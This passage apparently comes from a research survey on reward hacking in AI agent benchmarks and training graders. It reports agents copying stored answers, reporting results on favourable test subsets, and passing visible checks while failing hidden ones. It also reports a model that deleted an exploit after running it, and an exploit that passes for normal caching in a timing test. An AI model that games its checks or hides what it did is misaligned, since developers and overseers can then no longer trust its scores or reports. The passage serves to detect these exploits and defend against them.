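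Six of the eight were on a task that asked for a program to turn unfamiliar drawings into three-dimensional models. The submitted programs returned stored examples instead. Cole and colleagues had set the task's baseline at the score such copying would get, so three of the six earned nothing above it and the other three earned 3 to 21 points out of 100. The researchers later set all eight scores to zero, but the baseline had already removed most of the benefit of copying.

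Isolation also made a large difference to the scores of honest work. Solutions scored 18 points higher on the cases agents could see than on the hidden ones. In the software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every visible check and scored zero on the hidden cases. Using only the visible checks as a training reward would have reinforced those failures.

A small pilot can be enough to find problems. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) first gave an agent 12 scientific machine-learning tasks with their original code. They found severe gaming in five, such as reporting results on only a favorable part of the test data. They then rebuilt their tasks so that the agent had no access to the test data. A second agent computed the score, and a third audited the run. The auditors flagged no runs in the main experiment, although they had caught every known case from the pilot.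 The final benchmark also had different tasks and cleaner code, so isolation may not fully explain the improvement.

Zeng and colleagues report that the official Terminal Bench project uses an earlier version of their attack-and-repair loop to audit its tasks. This shows that the maintainers consider the loop useful, but not how many flawed tasks it has stopped. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* reports that the revisions in version 2.1 followed a review by the benchmark's users.

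Much less is public about the graders that laboratories use for training. OpenAI's two audits covered evaluations. Shao and colleagues note that Z.ai, a Chinese laboratory, used rules and a language-model judge to catch exploits while training and evaluating its model GLM-5.2, but this is monitoring rather than testing beforehand. Qi and colleagues knew that the production environments in their experiment were exploitable, so someone had evidently looked for flaws. None of these accounts gives the share of training environments that a laboratory attacked, repaired or discarded before a run, so outsiders can't judge how well laboratories test their graders.

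### Exploits and repairs that go unreported

Reported cases are a biased sample, partly because teams that don't read their transcripts have nothing to report. IQuest-Coder's copying was discovered because IQuestLab had published its run records, and few companies publish records of their training runs. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* explains that the developers of GSO, a code optimization benchmark, built a detector after seeing more and more exploits in their own tasks.

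Detectors miss cases too. Shao and colleagues checked theirs against 53 hand-labeled runs on science questions, and it caught 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied from a source. Some exploits also look like good engineering. Shao and colleagues constructed a probe in which a timing test used the same inputs for the warm-up and the measurement, so a program that stored its earlier results appeared extremely fast. Storing results is normal practice, so a reviewer who read only the submitted code would have had little reason to object. A model may also hide what it did. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's account that, in one case, its Mythos Preview model deleted an exploit after running it.

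The public record also leaves out successful tests, because a developer who repairs a grader before training has little reason to announce the flaw. A list of public failures therefore can't show how often testing works. OWE-Bench contains only 26 of the roughly 400 proposed tasks that passed the automated checks. Some of the others were too easy and some may have been exploitable, but these totals don't show how many failed for each reason.
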